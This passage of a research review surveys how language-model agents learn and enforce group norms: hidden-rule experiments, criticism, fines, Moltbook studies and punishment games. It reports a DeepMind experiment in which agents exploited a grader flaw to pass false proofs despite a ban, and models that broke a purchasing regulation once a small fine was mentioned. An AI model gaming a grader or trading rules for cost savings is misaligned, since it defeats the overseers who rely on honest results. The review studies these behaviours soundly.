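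The newcomer answers more accurately when it can see its peers' reasoning, so their refusal to share it is a real loss and counts as a sanction by exclusion. The peers refuse after every violation. In terms of the compliance condition, k is 2 and p is 1, so the main difficulty left is working out which behaviour is being punished.

Wynn and colleagues first gave the newcomer only a record of its last ten debates. It largely failed to follow the rules, and its accuracy stayed below 30 per cent. Replacing the model with Claude Sonnet, a much stronger one, did not solve the problem. They then added modules that use a second model to rewrite the newcomer's message before it goes out:

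- Direct Edit rewrites the message to match the patterns in past transcripts.
- Infer + Edit first writes down what the rule seems to be, then applies it.
- Contrastive compares the peers' messages with those for which the newcomer was refused, and looks for what sets them apart.
- Theory of Mind estimates what each peer believes the rule to be and whether that peer is enforcing it.

Rule-following improved a good deal, and Wynn and colleagues conclude that agents need a dedicated component for learning norms. The comparison is not quite fair, because the prompts differed. The memory-only newcomer's prompt contained no mention of a rule, only encouragement to restore the dialogue if others avoided discussion. Three of the modules had prompts explicitly stating that the peers were following some hidden standard, and two of these prompts included suggestions to look for things like required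 symbols. Some of the improvement may come from this hint, so a memory-only agent given the same hint would have been a better baseline.

Success varied widely by type of rule. The table gives averages across modules and models, and a rule can fall under more than one heading.

| Type of rule | Example | Rate of compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Add a symbol, emoji or fixed phrase | Include a check mark | 61% |
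| Add an invented word, or place something at the start or end | Begin with "gramblix" | about 45% |
| Use a word at least so many times | "correct" at least twice | 42% |
| Control the whole message | Fewer than 30 words | 32% |
| Replace a word with an invented one | "drendal" for "and" | 30% |
| Use a word an exact number of times | "true" exactly twice | 17% |

The order of the rules is more reliable than the percentages, because different parts of the paper give different rates for the same rule (79 and 55 per cent for the check mark). The rates also don't distinguish learning a rule from following it. An agent may have learned to write "drendal" instead of "and" but still use "and" by mistake in a long message, while a model that tends to write long messages can easily produce three paragraphs without having noticed that its peers demand them.

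Some of the differences have little to do with how complicated a rule is. With the Direct Edit module, the model Qwen3 8B followed the rule about opening with "gramblix" 62 per cent of the time, but less than 2 per cent of the time when the word was "zorbax".

Direct Edit did best overall, with an average of 61 per cent. It is also the only module that does not involve stating the rule or explaining why the peers refuse to answer. An agent can evidently comply quite well by sounding like its peers, so compliance is weak evidence that it understands the rule.

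### Copying habits that nobody enforces

To test whether a newcomer understood the sanction or only imitated its peers, Wynn and colleagues gave individual peers harmless habits on top of the shared rule. One peer might always include a star, for example, and another the word "side". No agent was refused an answer for leaving these out. A newcomer that understood the sanction would adopt the rule and ignore the habits.

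The newcomers copied both the rule and the habits. Combinations of module and model that followed the rule more often also copied the habits more often, and many copied the habits more than they followed the rule. In one run, the rule was to include a lightning bolt. The Theory of Mind module's written description of the rule included the lightning bolt, but also listed a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish" as requirements. The model therefore had the rule wrong before it started rewriting anything.

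Psychologists call the copying of unnecessary actions over-imitation, and young children often do it. A common explanation is that children assume an adult's odd action must be the proper way to do things. But they copy less when the unnecessary action leaves them worse off.

Copying all of the peers' peculiarities isn't clearly a mistake when doing so has no drawback. A message that contains every peculiarity is bound to contain the one the peers insist on, and a cautious newcomer to a human group might well do the same. In a more telling experiment, Wynn and colleagues made copying use up limited space. They capped the newcomer's messages at 200 words and gave the peers long-winded habits, such as opening with a sonnet or setting out the reasoning in at least twelve numbered steps. Both the newcomer and its module knew about the cap.

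A newcomer that knew which behaviour the peers enforced would have skipped the sonnet, but under the cap, accuracy and rule-following both fell steeply with nearly every module and model. With Gemma 4 31B, the best of the models used in the modules, both fell by more than half. Because performance fell most where copying had been most common before the cap, Wynn and colleagues infer that the models kept copying until they had no room left for the answer or the rule. This is the most likely explanation, though a direct count of copied habits under the cap would have been more convincing.

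The two modules designed to attend to sanctions, Contrastive and Theory of Mind, copied somewhat less than the others. Neither runs an experiment, such as leaving out the star once to see whether the peers still answer. Wynn and colleagues suggest that future designs include a check of whether the group would have sanctioned a message without a given feature, which is the same test done hypothetically.

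*NormGym* (2026), a test of how language-model agents pick up unfamiliar norms, found that agents learned from their own violations but not from the violations or compliance of others. Training did little to change this, though having agents predict which actions were permissible, for themselves and for others, helped somewhat. The finding is compatible with the success of Direct Edit, which works from transcripts of compliant peers, because Direct Edit can reproduce what the peers do without learning which parts of it they enforce. If the finding holds more widely, punishing one deviator will teach the other agents little, and a group may have to sanction each agent separately. Vinitsky and colleagues, by contrast, built their agents to learn from every penalty in the group.

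### Explicit criticism and stronger models

A newcomer that gets a silent refusal learns only that something in its last message was wrong. If it had the list of 48 rules, it could in principle identify the right one with six well-chosen messages, because six yes-or-no answers can distinguish 64 possibilities. Without the list, it has to think of the candidate rules itself. If a peer says that the check mark is missing, the newcomer knows immediately which rule it broke.

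Wynn and colleagues deliberately excluded explicit criticism, since it would have turned the task into following an instruction. Their results therefore probably understate how well the same models would respond to it. Such criticism would mainly help agents identify which behaviour is being punished, and would help them much less in following the rule. Telling an agent to use a word exactly twice does not make it better at counting, and even Gemma 4 31B kept to the exact-count rules only 28 per cent of the time.

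But criticism in real groups is often vaguer than this. A request to be more considerate, for example, doesn't specify which act was wrong. A critic may also be pursuing its own interest, like the agents that fired at rivals to get a berry. People seem to benefit from being told what a penalty is for. In a human experiment, *Punish and Voice* (2013) found that punishment increased cooperation when combined with a message about the norm.

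Köster and colleagues suggest that their beam could stand for criticism or mockery as well as physical punishment. The beam took 35 points from any agent it hit, so the agents had a reason to learn what they had been punished for. Criticism gives an agent such a reason only if something the agent already cares about depends on what the others think.

The small size of the newcomer model matters less than it might seem, because the model inside the module did most of the inference about the rule. The choice of that model greatly affected average compliance, which was 69 per cent with Gemma 4 31B, 36 per cent with Qwen3 8B and 35 per cent with GPT-5 nano. Wynn and colleagues nevertheless maintain that the gap is not merely a matter of prompting or scale. The word-limit experiment partly supports them, since the best model also did worse there. But all three models are much weaker than the strongest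 models of 2026, and Claude Sonnet failed under the prompt that never mentioned a rule. It is still unknown whether a leading model would work out the rule if it knew one existed, and drop the sonnet when the word limit was tight.

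## Criticism without a material penalty

Criticism alone imposes no material penalty, so s is zero in the compliance condition k × p × s ≥ b. The expected penalty is then zero however many agents criticize, and an agent that gains by deviating should keep doing so. Yet people spend a lot of effort criticizing one another, and it often works, so criticism must change something other than the immediate payoff.

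Criticism can tell an agent about a rule it didn't know it was breaking. This can eliminate the behaviour entirely, but only if every deviation was a mistake.

A reproach can also warn of future fines or exclusion. Suppose an agent gains 6 points by deviating and takes a reproach to mean a one-in-four chance of losing 30 points later. The expected loss is 7.5 points, so the agent does better to stop. It is still the prospect of a material penalty that deters the agent, and the warning will stop working if no penalty ever follows.

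Criticism that others hear can damage the target's reputation. If one remark reaches eight other members, and each has an even chance of refusing the deviator a deal worth 2 points, the deviator can expect to lose 8 points, although only one member criticised it. The listeners may give up very little by refusing, because they are only avoiding a bad partner. This makes second-order free-riding less of a problem than it is with fines.

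Finally, criticism may change what an agent considers appropriate, so that it stops the criticized behavior even if it expects to lose nothing by continuing. In everyday life these four routes usually operate together, but each should fail under different conditions.

| What criticism does | When it should fail |
|---|---|
| Informs the target of a rule | The target already knows the rule |
| Warns of later penalties | Penalties never follow |
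| Damages the target's reputation | Nobody else hears it, or those who do cannot choose whom to deal with |
| Changes what the target takes to be appropriate | The target never takes it in, or sees many others doing the same thing |

### Sanctions as context

The idea that criticism changes an agent's sense of what is appropriate is the hardest to express in terms of payoffs. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) proposes an account that doesn't use payoffs. It models a person as if the brain contained a language model that produces behaviour by continuing a pattern, as a language model does with text. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) develops the theory further and contrasts it with theories in which people maximise a reward.

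In the model, an actor receives an observation in words and adds relevant memories to it. It then answers a series of questions, adding each answer to the text before producing the next. For everyday behaviour, the questions are what kind of situation this is, what kind of person the actor is, and what such a person does in such a situation. The actor's answer to the last question is its action.

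In an example from Leibo and colleagues, memories affect an agent's choice without having numerical values attached to them. Alice sees an apple and a banana. If she remembers that she is hungry and likes apples, she will probably eat the apple. If she also remembers that her friend Bob asked her to save the apple for him, she will probably eat the banana. A memory that eating apples is forbidden would have a similar but probably stronger effect, and it would come up in many more situations than Bob's request.

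Criticism enters the model in the same way. Let c be the context in which an agent acts, and w the words of a critic. The formal definition of a sanction amounts to this:

$$P(\text{deviate} \mid c) > P(\text{comply} \mid c) \quad \text{but} \quad P(\text{deviate} \mid c, w) < P(\text{comply} \mid c, w)$$

In the strict sense used by Leibo and colleagues, criticism is a sanction only if the agent would more probably deviate than comply without it, and more probably comply than deviate with it. Elsewhere they use the word more loosely, for any expression of approval or disapproval. By the strict definition, a rebuke that leaves the agent's behaviour unchanged is not a sanction, however harsh it sounds, so an observer can't tell how many sanctions there were by counting rebukes alone.

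A sanction of this kind doesn't take a fixed number of points from its target, unlike a hit from the beam in Köster and colleagues' berry world. An agent in Leibo and colleagues' model has to learn from its culture that a frown or a hand gesture expresses disapproval. Criticism also influences people it isn't aimed at. If someone tells a friend that the prime minister behaved disgracefully, the prime minister will never hear it, but the friend learns something about how prime ministers ought to behave and may vote differently.

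A fine that satisfies the compliance condition removes the reason to deviate, but criticism in this model only makes deviation less likely. Suppose it cuts each agent's chance of deviating from 30 per cent a round to 5 per cent. A group of 24 agents will still produce an average of 1.2 deviations a round. To eliminate the behaviour, criticism has to make it extremely unlikely and keep it that way.

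Whether criticism can change an agent's behaviour depends on where the agent stores the norm. Leibo and colleagues distinguish explicit norms, which an actor can put into words and must recall to apply, from implicit norms, which repetition has built into the network. When the two conflict, they expect the actor to follow the implicit norm, just as training a language model changes its behaviour more robustly than prompting it does. Most language-model agents' weights, the numbers set by training, stay fixed during use. Peer criticism can therefore reach these agents only as text, so it should have difficulty overriding a habit from training. It will also stop working once the text is no longer in the agent's context or memory.

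The theory is difficult to test against its rivals because behaviour alone will seldom show which account is right. Leibo and colleagues argue that pattern completion can explain the effects of incentives more simply, since an actor may have learned that people like it avoid fines. YS's agents kept quiet about their objections in groups where nobody could impose a penalty, which fits the theory well but also fits plain conformity. One of the theory's more specific conjectures is that newcomers will adopt a group's norms by watching it sanction others. In *NormGym*, agents learned from their own violations but not from other agents', which counts against that conjecture, at least for the models tested.

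### Disapproval among people

Evidence from the public goods game suggests that disapproval can influence people even without a fine. The economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter showed that players contribute more when they can pay to reduce one another's earnings. In *Monetary and non Monetary Punishment in the Voluntary Contribution Mechanism*, Masclet, Noussair and colleagues (2002) added a version in which players could express disapproval with points that had no effect on earnings. The symbolic points alone raised average contributions and average earnings, though by less than monetary punishment did. Masclet and colleagues concluded that fines work partly because they express disapproval.

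A narrowly self-interested player would ignore such points. It is less clear which of the four routes explains why real players responded to them. They knew how the game worked, but they may have learned from the points how much the others expected them to give. When the same people play together repeatedly, disapproval may also warn them that the others are about to stop contributing. The experiment rules out a direct loss of money as the explanation, but it doesn't show that people had changed their minds about what was right. Disapproval raised average contributions but did not eliminate free-riding.

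In *Reciprocity, weak or strong?*, the philosopher Francesco Guala (2012) argues that laboratory games have given costly punishment too much prominence, and that there is no evidence that the small egalitarian societies anthropologists have studied use it to enforce cooperation. Historical communities typically solved cooperation problems with institutions that coordinated punishment, lowered its cost and gave people reason to expect further dealings with one another. On this view, experiments show that people want to punish those who behave badly, but not that they do so at their own expense outside the laboratory. *Gossip as an effective and low cost form of punishment*, a commentary on the article, adds that in most field settings the same motives probably lead to ridicule, ostracism and gossip, which cost the punisher little or nothing.

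This is a good reason to take criticism seriously, but a weaker reason to think that words alone are enough. Ostracism is a material penalty, since an outcast loses trade, help and protection. Gossip can lead to the same losses by warning others about a bad partner, and ridicule may hurt partly because it suggests that worse will follow. Guala's argument is about the burden on the people who enforce a norm, and a penalty that is easy for them to impose can still ruin its target.

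### When a fine becomes a price

When a group already disapproves of a behaviour, adding a material penalty can make it more common. In a study of daycare centres by the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini (2000), more parents collected their children late after the centres began to fine them for it. A common explanation is that parents had seen lateness as something one shouldn't do, and came to see it as a service they could buy.

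Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, looked for the same effect in language models. Twelve models each acted as a company's purchasing assistant, with instructions to keep costs in mind, and chose a supplier of printer toner. The cheapest supplier charged $2,800, while the cheapest one with an environmental certificate charged $5,200 and took longer to deliver. The prompt included a state regulation that required certified suppliers for purchases over $1,000. One version mentioned no penalty, and another also said that an audit was unlikely and that the fine was $2,400, the amount the company would save by breaking the rule. The table shows how often each model complied.

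| Model | Rule alone | Rule with a weak fine |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 34% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | 48% |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 83% | 62% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 96% | 84% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 88% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 100% | 93% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 100% | 96% |
| Each of the other five models | 100% | 100% |

A pure cost-benefit reasoner would have bought the cheapest toner in both versions, but ten of the twelve models followed the rule every time when no fine was mentioned. Seven complied less when the prompt mentioned a fine, two of them much less. A natural explanation, based on Leibo and colleagues' theory, is that the fine changes how the agent sees its situation, from one about what the rules require to one about which option costs least.

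The prompt also supports a simpler explanation, because it said an audit was unlikely when it introduced the fine, and an agent could reasonably infer that the state didn't care much about the rule. Testing the fine without the remark about audits would help to separate the two explanations. The daycare effect doesn't always occur among people either. In a follow-up to the experiment with disapproval points, players contributed more when they had both symbolic and monetary sanctions than when they had only one.

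Okamoto and colleagues found that models mentioned the regulation in their stated reasoning in 96 per cent of the more than 6,000 violations across all their experiments. A critic who only pointed out the regulation would therefore usually have added no new information.

### Objections in a swarm of mathematics agents

In a Google DeepMind experiment, agents that knew cheating was forbidden did it in front of their peers. According to Clark, in the AI research newsletter *Import AI 472*, the company set 100 agents, all running Gemini 3.1 Pro, to work on 71 mathematics problems, from simple exercises to open conjectures. The organisers forbade cheating in the prompt and warned that they would detect it and give no credit. Agents could post on a public board and send one another private messages. Proofs that passed an automatic grader went into a library that all the agents could read. Agents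 could also report bugs and grievances to the organisers, though nobody was monitoring the reports.

After 57 minutes the agents had correctly solved 37 problems. One agent, prover-theta, then discovered a flaw in the grader that let false proofs pass. The exploit spread through the library and later through messages between agents. Within 27 minutes the agents had "solved" the remaining 34 problems.

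| Agents | Share | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9% | Used the flaw despite the prompt |
| Converts | 5% | Hesitated at first, then used it |
| Whistleblowers | 24% | Refused to cheat and objected |
| Unaware | 62% | Went on working without noticing |

Among the objectors, prover-beta alerted other agents privately, filed bug reports demanding disqualifications, and wrote in its research journal that it would prove nothing more until integrity was restored. Prover-rho wrote on the public board that all the problems had been solved by trickery, and added, "This conference is a sham!" Prover-phi demanded that the organisers take credit away from the cheats and reopen the problems. It also suspected that the exercise was a test of the agents' alignment, which makes its protest harder to interpret. Several objectors proposed technical repairs to the grader, as did some agents that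 had used the flaw, including prover-zeta and prover-iota.

None of this stopped the cheating, which continued until no problems were left. There were 24 critics and 14 cheats, but much of the critics' effort went into appeals to organisers who weren't reading them, and the conditions were bad for every kind of criticism. The cheats already knew the rule from their prompt. Some agents had watched false proofs pass the grader and concluded that the threatened penalty was a bluff. A bad reputation had no consequences, because no agent could dispute another's proof or remove it from the library. Meanwhile, the library was filling up with examples of successful cheating.

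Honest agents were also at a growing disadvantage. A problem disappeared from the pool as soon as any agent had a proof accepted, so an honest agent could spend a long time on a problem and then lose it to a cheat. Clark reports that this competition led the converts to start cheating. In the compliance condition, b was growing while s stayed at zero.

The objections may have kept some agents honest. To find out, the researchers would have needed a comparison in which agents couldn't communicate their objections, and Clark describes only one run. Most of the agents never noticed the cheating, so their honesty is no evidence either way. The DeepMind researchers see the objections as a promising sign that groups of agents could govern themselves, provided they have graduated sanctions and a way to settle disputes. The objections do show that some agents will speak up unprompted, but the experiment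 provides no evidence of how much good it would do if they could also impose penalties.

### Warnings and complaints on Moltbook

A much larger body of criticism between agents comes from Moltbook, a forum modelled on Reddit that opened in January 2026. Agents post, comment and vote there, and people are officially only allowed to watch. Many of the agents run on OpenClaw, free software that lets anyone operate an agent from their own computer.

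In *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, Manik and Wang (2026) examined 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments. They classed a post as an instruction if it contained words such as "run", "use" or "must", and 18.4 per cent of posts did. They counted a comment as enforcing a norm if it contained a phrase such as "unsafe", "risky" or "don't do this". Such comments made up a larger share of replies to instructions than of replies to other posts. Insults were rare in both sets of replies. Manik and Wang infer that agents selectively challenge risky content without human oversight.

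Because the method relies on keywords, it can mistake agreement for enforcement. If a post advised agents that they must never run code from strangers, and a reply agreed that such code is risky, the method would count the post as an instruction and the reply as enforcement. Manik and Wang acknowledge that they don't know whether any agent acted on the instructions, so they also can't tell whether a warning stopped one from doing so.

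Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, studied a clearer case of unwelcome behaviour. Agents had flooded the forum with standardised blocks of code for trading a token. These made up 57.2 per cent of more than a million posts in the first month, and 96 per cent of those on 9 February. Feng and colleagues looked in 160 communities unrelated to such trading and found 886 distinct posts that discussed the flood in ordinary language. Of these, 305 were complaints, from mild ones ("my feed is 90% JSON blobs", JSON being a data format) to direct objections. Complaints appeared in 21 of the 30 communities that had received the spam and discussed it, and in 30 of the 60 that had discussed it without receiving any.

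Here, at least, the critics were clearly objecting to the trading posts. Feng and colleagues go further and write that agents "actively enforce" their norms, but the data don't support this. There were about 600,000 trading posts, and many of the complaints were addressed to the community at large, so the offending agents may never have read them. Trading posts did decline after a single day that accounted for about 60 per cent of them, but Feng and colleagues did not test whether the complaints contributed.

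### Challenges that go unanswered

Zhang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Repair When Challenged — or Just Reply?*, compared how commenters responded to challenges in five Moltbook communities and five paired Reddit communities on similar subjects. They used Reddit comments from 2018 to 2021 to avoid text written by language models. They counted a reply to a comment as a challenge if it contained a phrase such as "source?", "that's wrong" or "disagree". They then checked whether challenged commenters came back, and whether those commenters clarified, corrected or apologised, which the paper calls repair.

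| | Moltbook | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Comments that reply to another comment | 6.4% | 66.3% |
| Challenges after which the author returned | 1.2% | 40.9% |
| Challenges that led to a longer exchange | 0.09% | 38.5% |
| Challenges that the author answered with a repair | 0% | 2.6% |

Zhang and colleagues found no repairs after 1,006 challenges on Moltbook. Their keyword method misses about half of all repairs, and looser definitions yield a few, but even with a generous correction they estimate a repair rate of around 1 per cent.

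The method also counts some comments as challenges when they are not. The paper's example of an ignored challenge is a comment advising developers to "stop trying to compress values into clean rules", which seems to qualify because it contains the word "stop". When Zhang and colleagues removed the ambiguous phrases from their lists, only 231 challenges remained on Moltbook, but the rates at which authors returned hardly changed, at 1.5 per cent on Moltbook and 44.5 per cent on Reddit.

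Most of the gap in the table between AI agents on Moltbook and people on Reddit reflects how often they return to a discussion after any reply, rather than how they respond to criticism. Zhang and colleagues found that authors on Moltbook returned in fewer than 2 per cent of cases whether or not the reply was a challenge, so they were ignoring praise and questions as well. For Reddit, the researchers matched each challenge with an unchallenging reply at a similar point in the same discussion. Authors returned 43.5 per cent of the time after the challenge and 37.4 per cent after the other reply, so a challenge added only about 6 percentage points.

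The agents may not have seen the replies. Zhang and colleagues asked one of the Claude models to respond to a set of discussions. When the challenge was visible, 48 to 52 per cent of its responses contained the language of repair, compared with 6 to 8 per cent when the challenge was hidden. The model can evidently respond to criticism it sees. However, phrases such as "fair point" and "thanks for" counted as repair, and a language model produces these easily, so an agent that apologises may still repeat the behaviour.

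The forum's design helps to explain the silence. In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) report that a typical agent downloads a checklist from Moltbook every 30 minutes by default and works through it, reading the feed and perhaps writing a comment or a post. In their data, 91.4 per cent of authors never returned to the discussions they had started. Zerhoudi and colleagues also compared 41 archived copies of the site's instructions with the agents' behaviour. They found that hard limits, such as a cap on posting rate, took effect immediately, but agents ignored advice, such as to upvote good posts, until it became a step in the checklist.

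In Leibo and colleagues' terms, criticism can't act as a sanction if it never enters the target's context. Some agents also have instructions to avoid arguments. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) includes the operating rules for a cautious type of Moltbook agent, which require it to disengage if another agent challenges it. An outside observer can't distinguish an agent that follows such a rule from one that never read the challenge.

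### How far people steered the agents

All of this assumes that the agents on Moltbook were acting on their own, which is doubtful. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that about 17,000 human accounts operated the site's claimed 1.5 million agents, and that a security flaw let people post as any agent. Some of the agents' exploits, such as founding a religion, became famous worldwide. Li traced six of these episodes to the accounts that started them and found none that began with a clearly autonomous agent.

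Li used the timing of posts to estimate which agents were acting autonomously and which were prompted by people. An agent that wakes on a schedule posts at regular intervals, while one prompted by a person posts irregularly. For each author, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by their average length. A ratio below 0.5 suggests an autonomous agent, and one above 1 suggests human prompting. Of 7,807 authors with at least three posts, 26.5 per cent looked autonomous, 36.8 per cent looked human-prompted, and the rest fell in between.

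After the site had been offline for about 44 hours, owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7 per cent had irregular timing, compared with 36.9 per cent overall. This supports treating irregular timing as a sign of human involvement, but timing can't show what a person told an agent to do. An agent that posts at regular intervals may still be following its owner's detailed instructions.

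The objection seriously weakens the claim that agents warn one another without human involvement, because a person may have prompted or written any given warning. A few accounts can also distort the totals. Li found that four accounts had produced 32 per cent of all comments in the data. However, Li also found that signs of human prompting faded quickly as a conversation went on, so replies are probably more the agents' own work than opening posts are.

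Human steering is a less convincing explanation for the unanswered challenges. If people had been closely directing the discussions, authors would probably have returned more often, as people do on Reddit. However, people who use agents to advertise might never look at the replies. Repeating both analyses with only the authors whose timing looks autonomous would show how much human steering affects the results.

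### Changes in later behaviour

An agent could ignore a critic in public and still change its behavior. Studies of Moltbook disagree about whether agents respond to feedback at all. Li, Li and Zhou (2026) found in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* that agents' posts did not adapt to votes and comments, and that agents kept to their own subjects and style whoever they interacted with. Feng and colleagues report that agents posted more after their most popular post and moved further from the interests in their profiles. But they also found that agents drift from their profiles during their first week anyway, so some of the change they attribute to popularity may only reflect the passage of time.

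Even if upvotes affect agents, disapproval may not. Moltbook provides very little disapproval to learn from. Zerhoudi and colleagues found downvotes on only 1,084 of 6.7 million comments.

Zhang and colleagues made the most direct attempt to measure the effect of criticism. They compared the later comments of challenged authors with those of similar unchallenged authors, measuring comment length, the use of cautious phrases such as "maybe", and how often the authors challenged others. On Moltbook, with 234 authors in each group, they found no significant difference. On Reddit, challenged authors wrote slightly longer and more cautious comments afterwards. But the apparent effect was larger on average when the researchers repeated the analysis with a false, earlier date for each challenge, so these authors had evidently been changing before they were challenged.

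These are measures of style, and a critic usually objects to something more specific, such as a dangerous command. To see whether the objection has an effect, researchers would need to compare how often agents post such commands again after an objection with how often they do so after getting no reply. None of the Moltbook studies makes that comparison.

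## Costly punishment between language-model agents

In a laboratory game, unlike on a forum such as Moltbook, researchers know the size of every penalty and can record what the punished player does next. Results from games with human players offer a benchmark for language-model agents.

### How people respond

In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (working paper 1999, journal article 2000), Fehr and Gächter had 112 students play the four-player public goods game with 20 tokens each and a return of 0.4 per token. Everyone played ten rounds with a chance to punish and ten without, and the order varied. Some students stayed in the same group, while others joined a new random group each round.

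In the punishment rounds, players saw what each of the others had contributed and could assign up to ten points to any of them. The word "punishment" never appeared in the instructions. Each point took away 10 per cent of what the target had earned that round. One point cost the punisher 1 token, five cost 9 and ten cost 30. Players learned how many points they had received, but not from whom.

If everyone cared only about money, this option would change nothing. Nobody would pay to punish in the last round, because no later round could repay the expense, so nobody would have a reason to contribute in that round. The same reasoning then applies to each earlier round in turn. The students behaved quite differently, as the table of their average contributions (out of 20) shows.

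| | All rounds, no punishment | All rounds, punishment | Last round, no punishment | Last round, punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **New group each round** | 3.7 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| **Same group throughout** | 7.5 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 18.2 |

Contributions jumped in the first round that allowed punishment, before anyone had used it, and fell as soon as the researchers removed the option.

Players mostly punished those who contributed less than the others. In the stable groups, someone who contributed 14 to 20 tokens less than the others' average received 6.8 punishment points, which easily satisfies the compliance condition. A player who keeps everything while the other three contribute everything earns 44 tokens. The 6.8 points cut that to about 14, far below the 32 that the player would have earned by contributing. Three points would have been enough and would have cost each of the other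 players 1 token.

*Altruistic punishment in humans* (Fehr and Gächter, 2002) describes a later experiment with six rounds without punishment followed by six with it. According to a review by Sigmund (2007), contributions fell at first and rose quickly once players could punish, even when they knew they would never meet the same person twice. In that situation, a punisher pays to reform somebody whose later contributions will benefit only other people. A narrowly self-interested player would leave punishment to others, but evidently enough people punish to raise contributions.

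The economists Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter (2008) ran a similar game in 16 cities around the world. In some cities, players punished people who had contributed more than them almost as heavily as people who had contributed less. Punishing those who cooperate or comply is called antisocial punishment. Where it was common, punishment raised cooperation much less. One explanation is that low contributors take revenge on the people they suspect of having fined them.

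Antisocial punishment changes the compliance condition because an agent risks a penalty whether it complies or deviates. The gain from deviating, b, must then be no larger than the penalty for deviating minus the penalty for complying. In the four-player game, where a player gains 12 tokens by keeping everything, a fine of 15 deters free-riding if contributors lose nothing, but not if they lose 5, because the difference is then only 10.

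### The same game with Qwen agents

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, tested six versions of the open model Qwen 2.5, ranging from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on this game. Groups of four copies of one model played ten rounds. Each agent could assign up to ten points to each of the others. Each point cost the sender 1 token and took 3 from the target.

In the human data that Teo uses for comparison, the option to punish raised final-round contributions from 3.0 tokens to 15.2. With the agents, it lowered them slightly at every model size.

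| Parameters | Last round, no punishment | Last round, punishment | Extra punishment received per extra token contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 9.78 | 9.53 | 0.07 |
| 1.5 billion | 12.99 | 10.79 | 0.62 |
| 3 billion | 11.45 | 9.12 | −0.01 |
| 7 billion | 15.56 | 13.59 | 0.54 |
| 14 billion | 12.47 | 10.29 | 0.41 |
| 32 billion | 8.01 | 7.50 | −0.25 |

A positive number in the last column means antisocial punishment. Three of the models punished the most generous members most heavily. Only the largest model clearly directed its punishment at low contributors.

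Revenge doesn't seem to explain the antisocial punishment. At every size, the punishment an agent received in one round had almost no correlation with the punishment it gave in the next. Teo suggests that the antisocial models punish whoever stands out by contributing the most, starting in the first round. That fits the models with 1.5 and 14 billion parameters, but the 7-billion model punished low contributors in the first round and switched to high contributors only later.

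The agents' targets also changed considerably when Teo relabelled the points as a punishment, a deduction or a fee, although the label had no consistent effect on contributions. Teo therefore treats the antisocial pattern as a secondary finding that needs replication.

Teo also acknowledges a measurement problem. The agents stated their punishment decisions in text, and the program that read their replies recorded a zero when it could not find a number, so the agents may have tried to punish more than the data show. Teo expects this to matter little for the measures of targeting and revenge, because they are relative. But false zeros scattered among real values usually weaken a correlation, so the study could have missed some retaliation.

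None of the six models could have matched the human gain of 12 tokens, because contributions are capped at 20 tokens and the agents already contributed too much without punishment to rise that far. Most of the human gain comes from preventing the collapse in contributions that happens without punishment, and the Qwen agents' contributions did not collapse. The limited room to rise explains why there was no large gain, but it doesn't explain the losses.

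The agents may not have known that others had punished them. The contribution prompts that Teo reproduces list past contributions and the agent's own earnings, but not punishments. If agents saw the same prompts in the punishment condition, they could have seen a fine only as an unexplained drop in earnings. An agent that contributed generously and then earned little might sensibly have contributed less afterward. Repeating the experiment with every penalty stated in the prompt would show how much this affected the result.

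### Models that punish heavily

The twelve models in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* were R1-Distill, which was trained to reason, and models from the Qwen, Gemma, Phi, Mistral and Llama families. All were small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card. They played under almost the same rules as Teo's agents. In four of the models, final contributions fell when punishment was available, by as much as 53 per cent of the endowment, or more than 10 points out of 20.

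Most of the models used punishment freely. At the median, agents punished in 97 per cent of runs and spent 2.5 points each per round. Each point spent removed three from the target, so the average agent in such a group lost about 10 points a round, 2.5 that it spent and 7.5 that others took from it. A group member gains only slightly more, 12 points, when everyone moves from contributing nothing to contributing everything, so punishment on this scale would have to be extremely effective to be worthwhile.

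The models that spent most on punishment also had the largest falls in contributions, with a correlation of −0.84 across eleven models. The benchmark's conclusion is that the agents respond to punishment in the opposite way from people. This is plausible, but two other explanations fit the correlation equally well. Low contributions may have provoked the punishment, or the agents may have punished high contributors, as some of Teo's agents did. If high contributors were punished, contributing less would have been a reasonable response.

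Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B never punished anyone, and their contributions did not change. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B already contributed everything without punishment, and Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 contributed nearly everything, so punishment could hardly have raised their contributions. Only one of the eleven models with enough data, Qwen3-32B, showed the decline in contributions that punishment prevents among people.

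### Simulations in which punishment worked

Punishment looks much more effective in Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*. Their agents, running Llama 3 70B, faced the diner's dilemma, in which people who have agreed to split a restaurant bill are each tempted to order an expensive meal. Eight agents dined in two groups of four and chose between a budget and a premium meal. Each began with one of four strategies based on Boyd and Richerson's model:

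- Moralists order the budget meal and punish anyone who shirks at any level.
- Cooperator-punishers order the budget meal and punish those who don't.
- Easy-going cooperators order the budget meal and never punish.
- Reluctant cooperators order the premium meal until somebody punishes them, and the budget meal from then on.

After each of ten meals, every agent A compared its payoff, π<sub>A</sub>, with that of a randomly chosen agent B, and adopted B's strategy with probability

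$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\pi_B - \pi_A)}}$$

With equal payoffs the chance of switching is 50 per cent, and if B is 3 points ahead it is 95 per cent.

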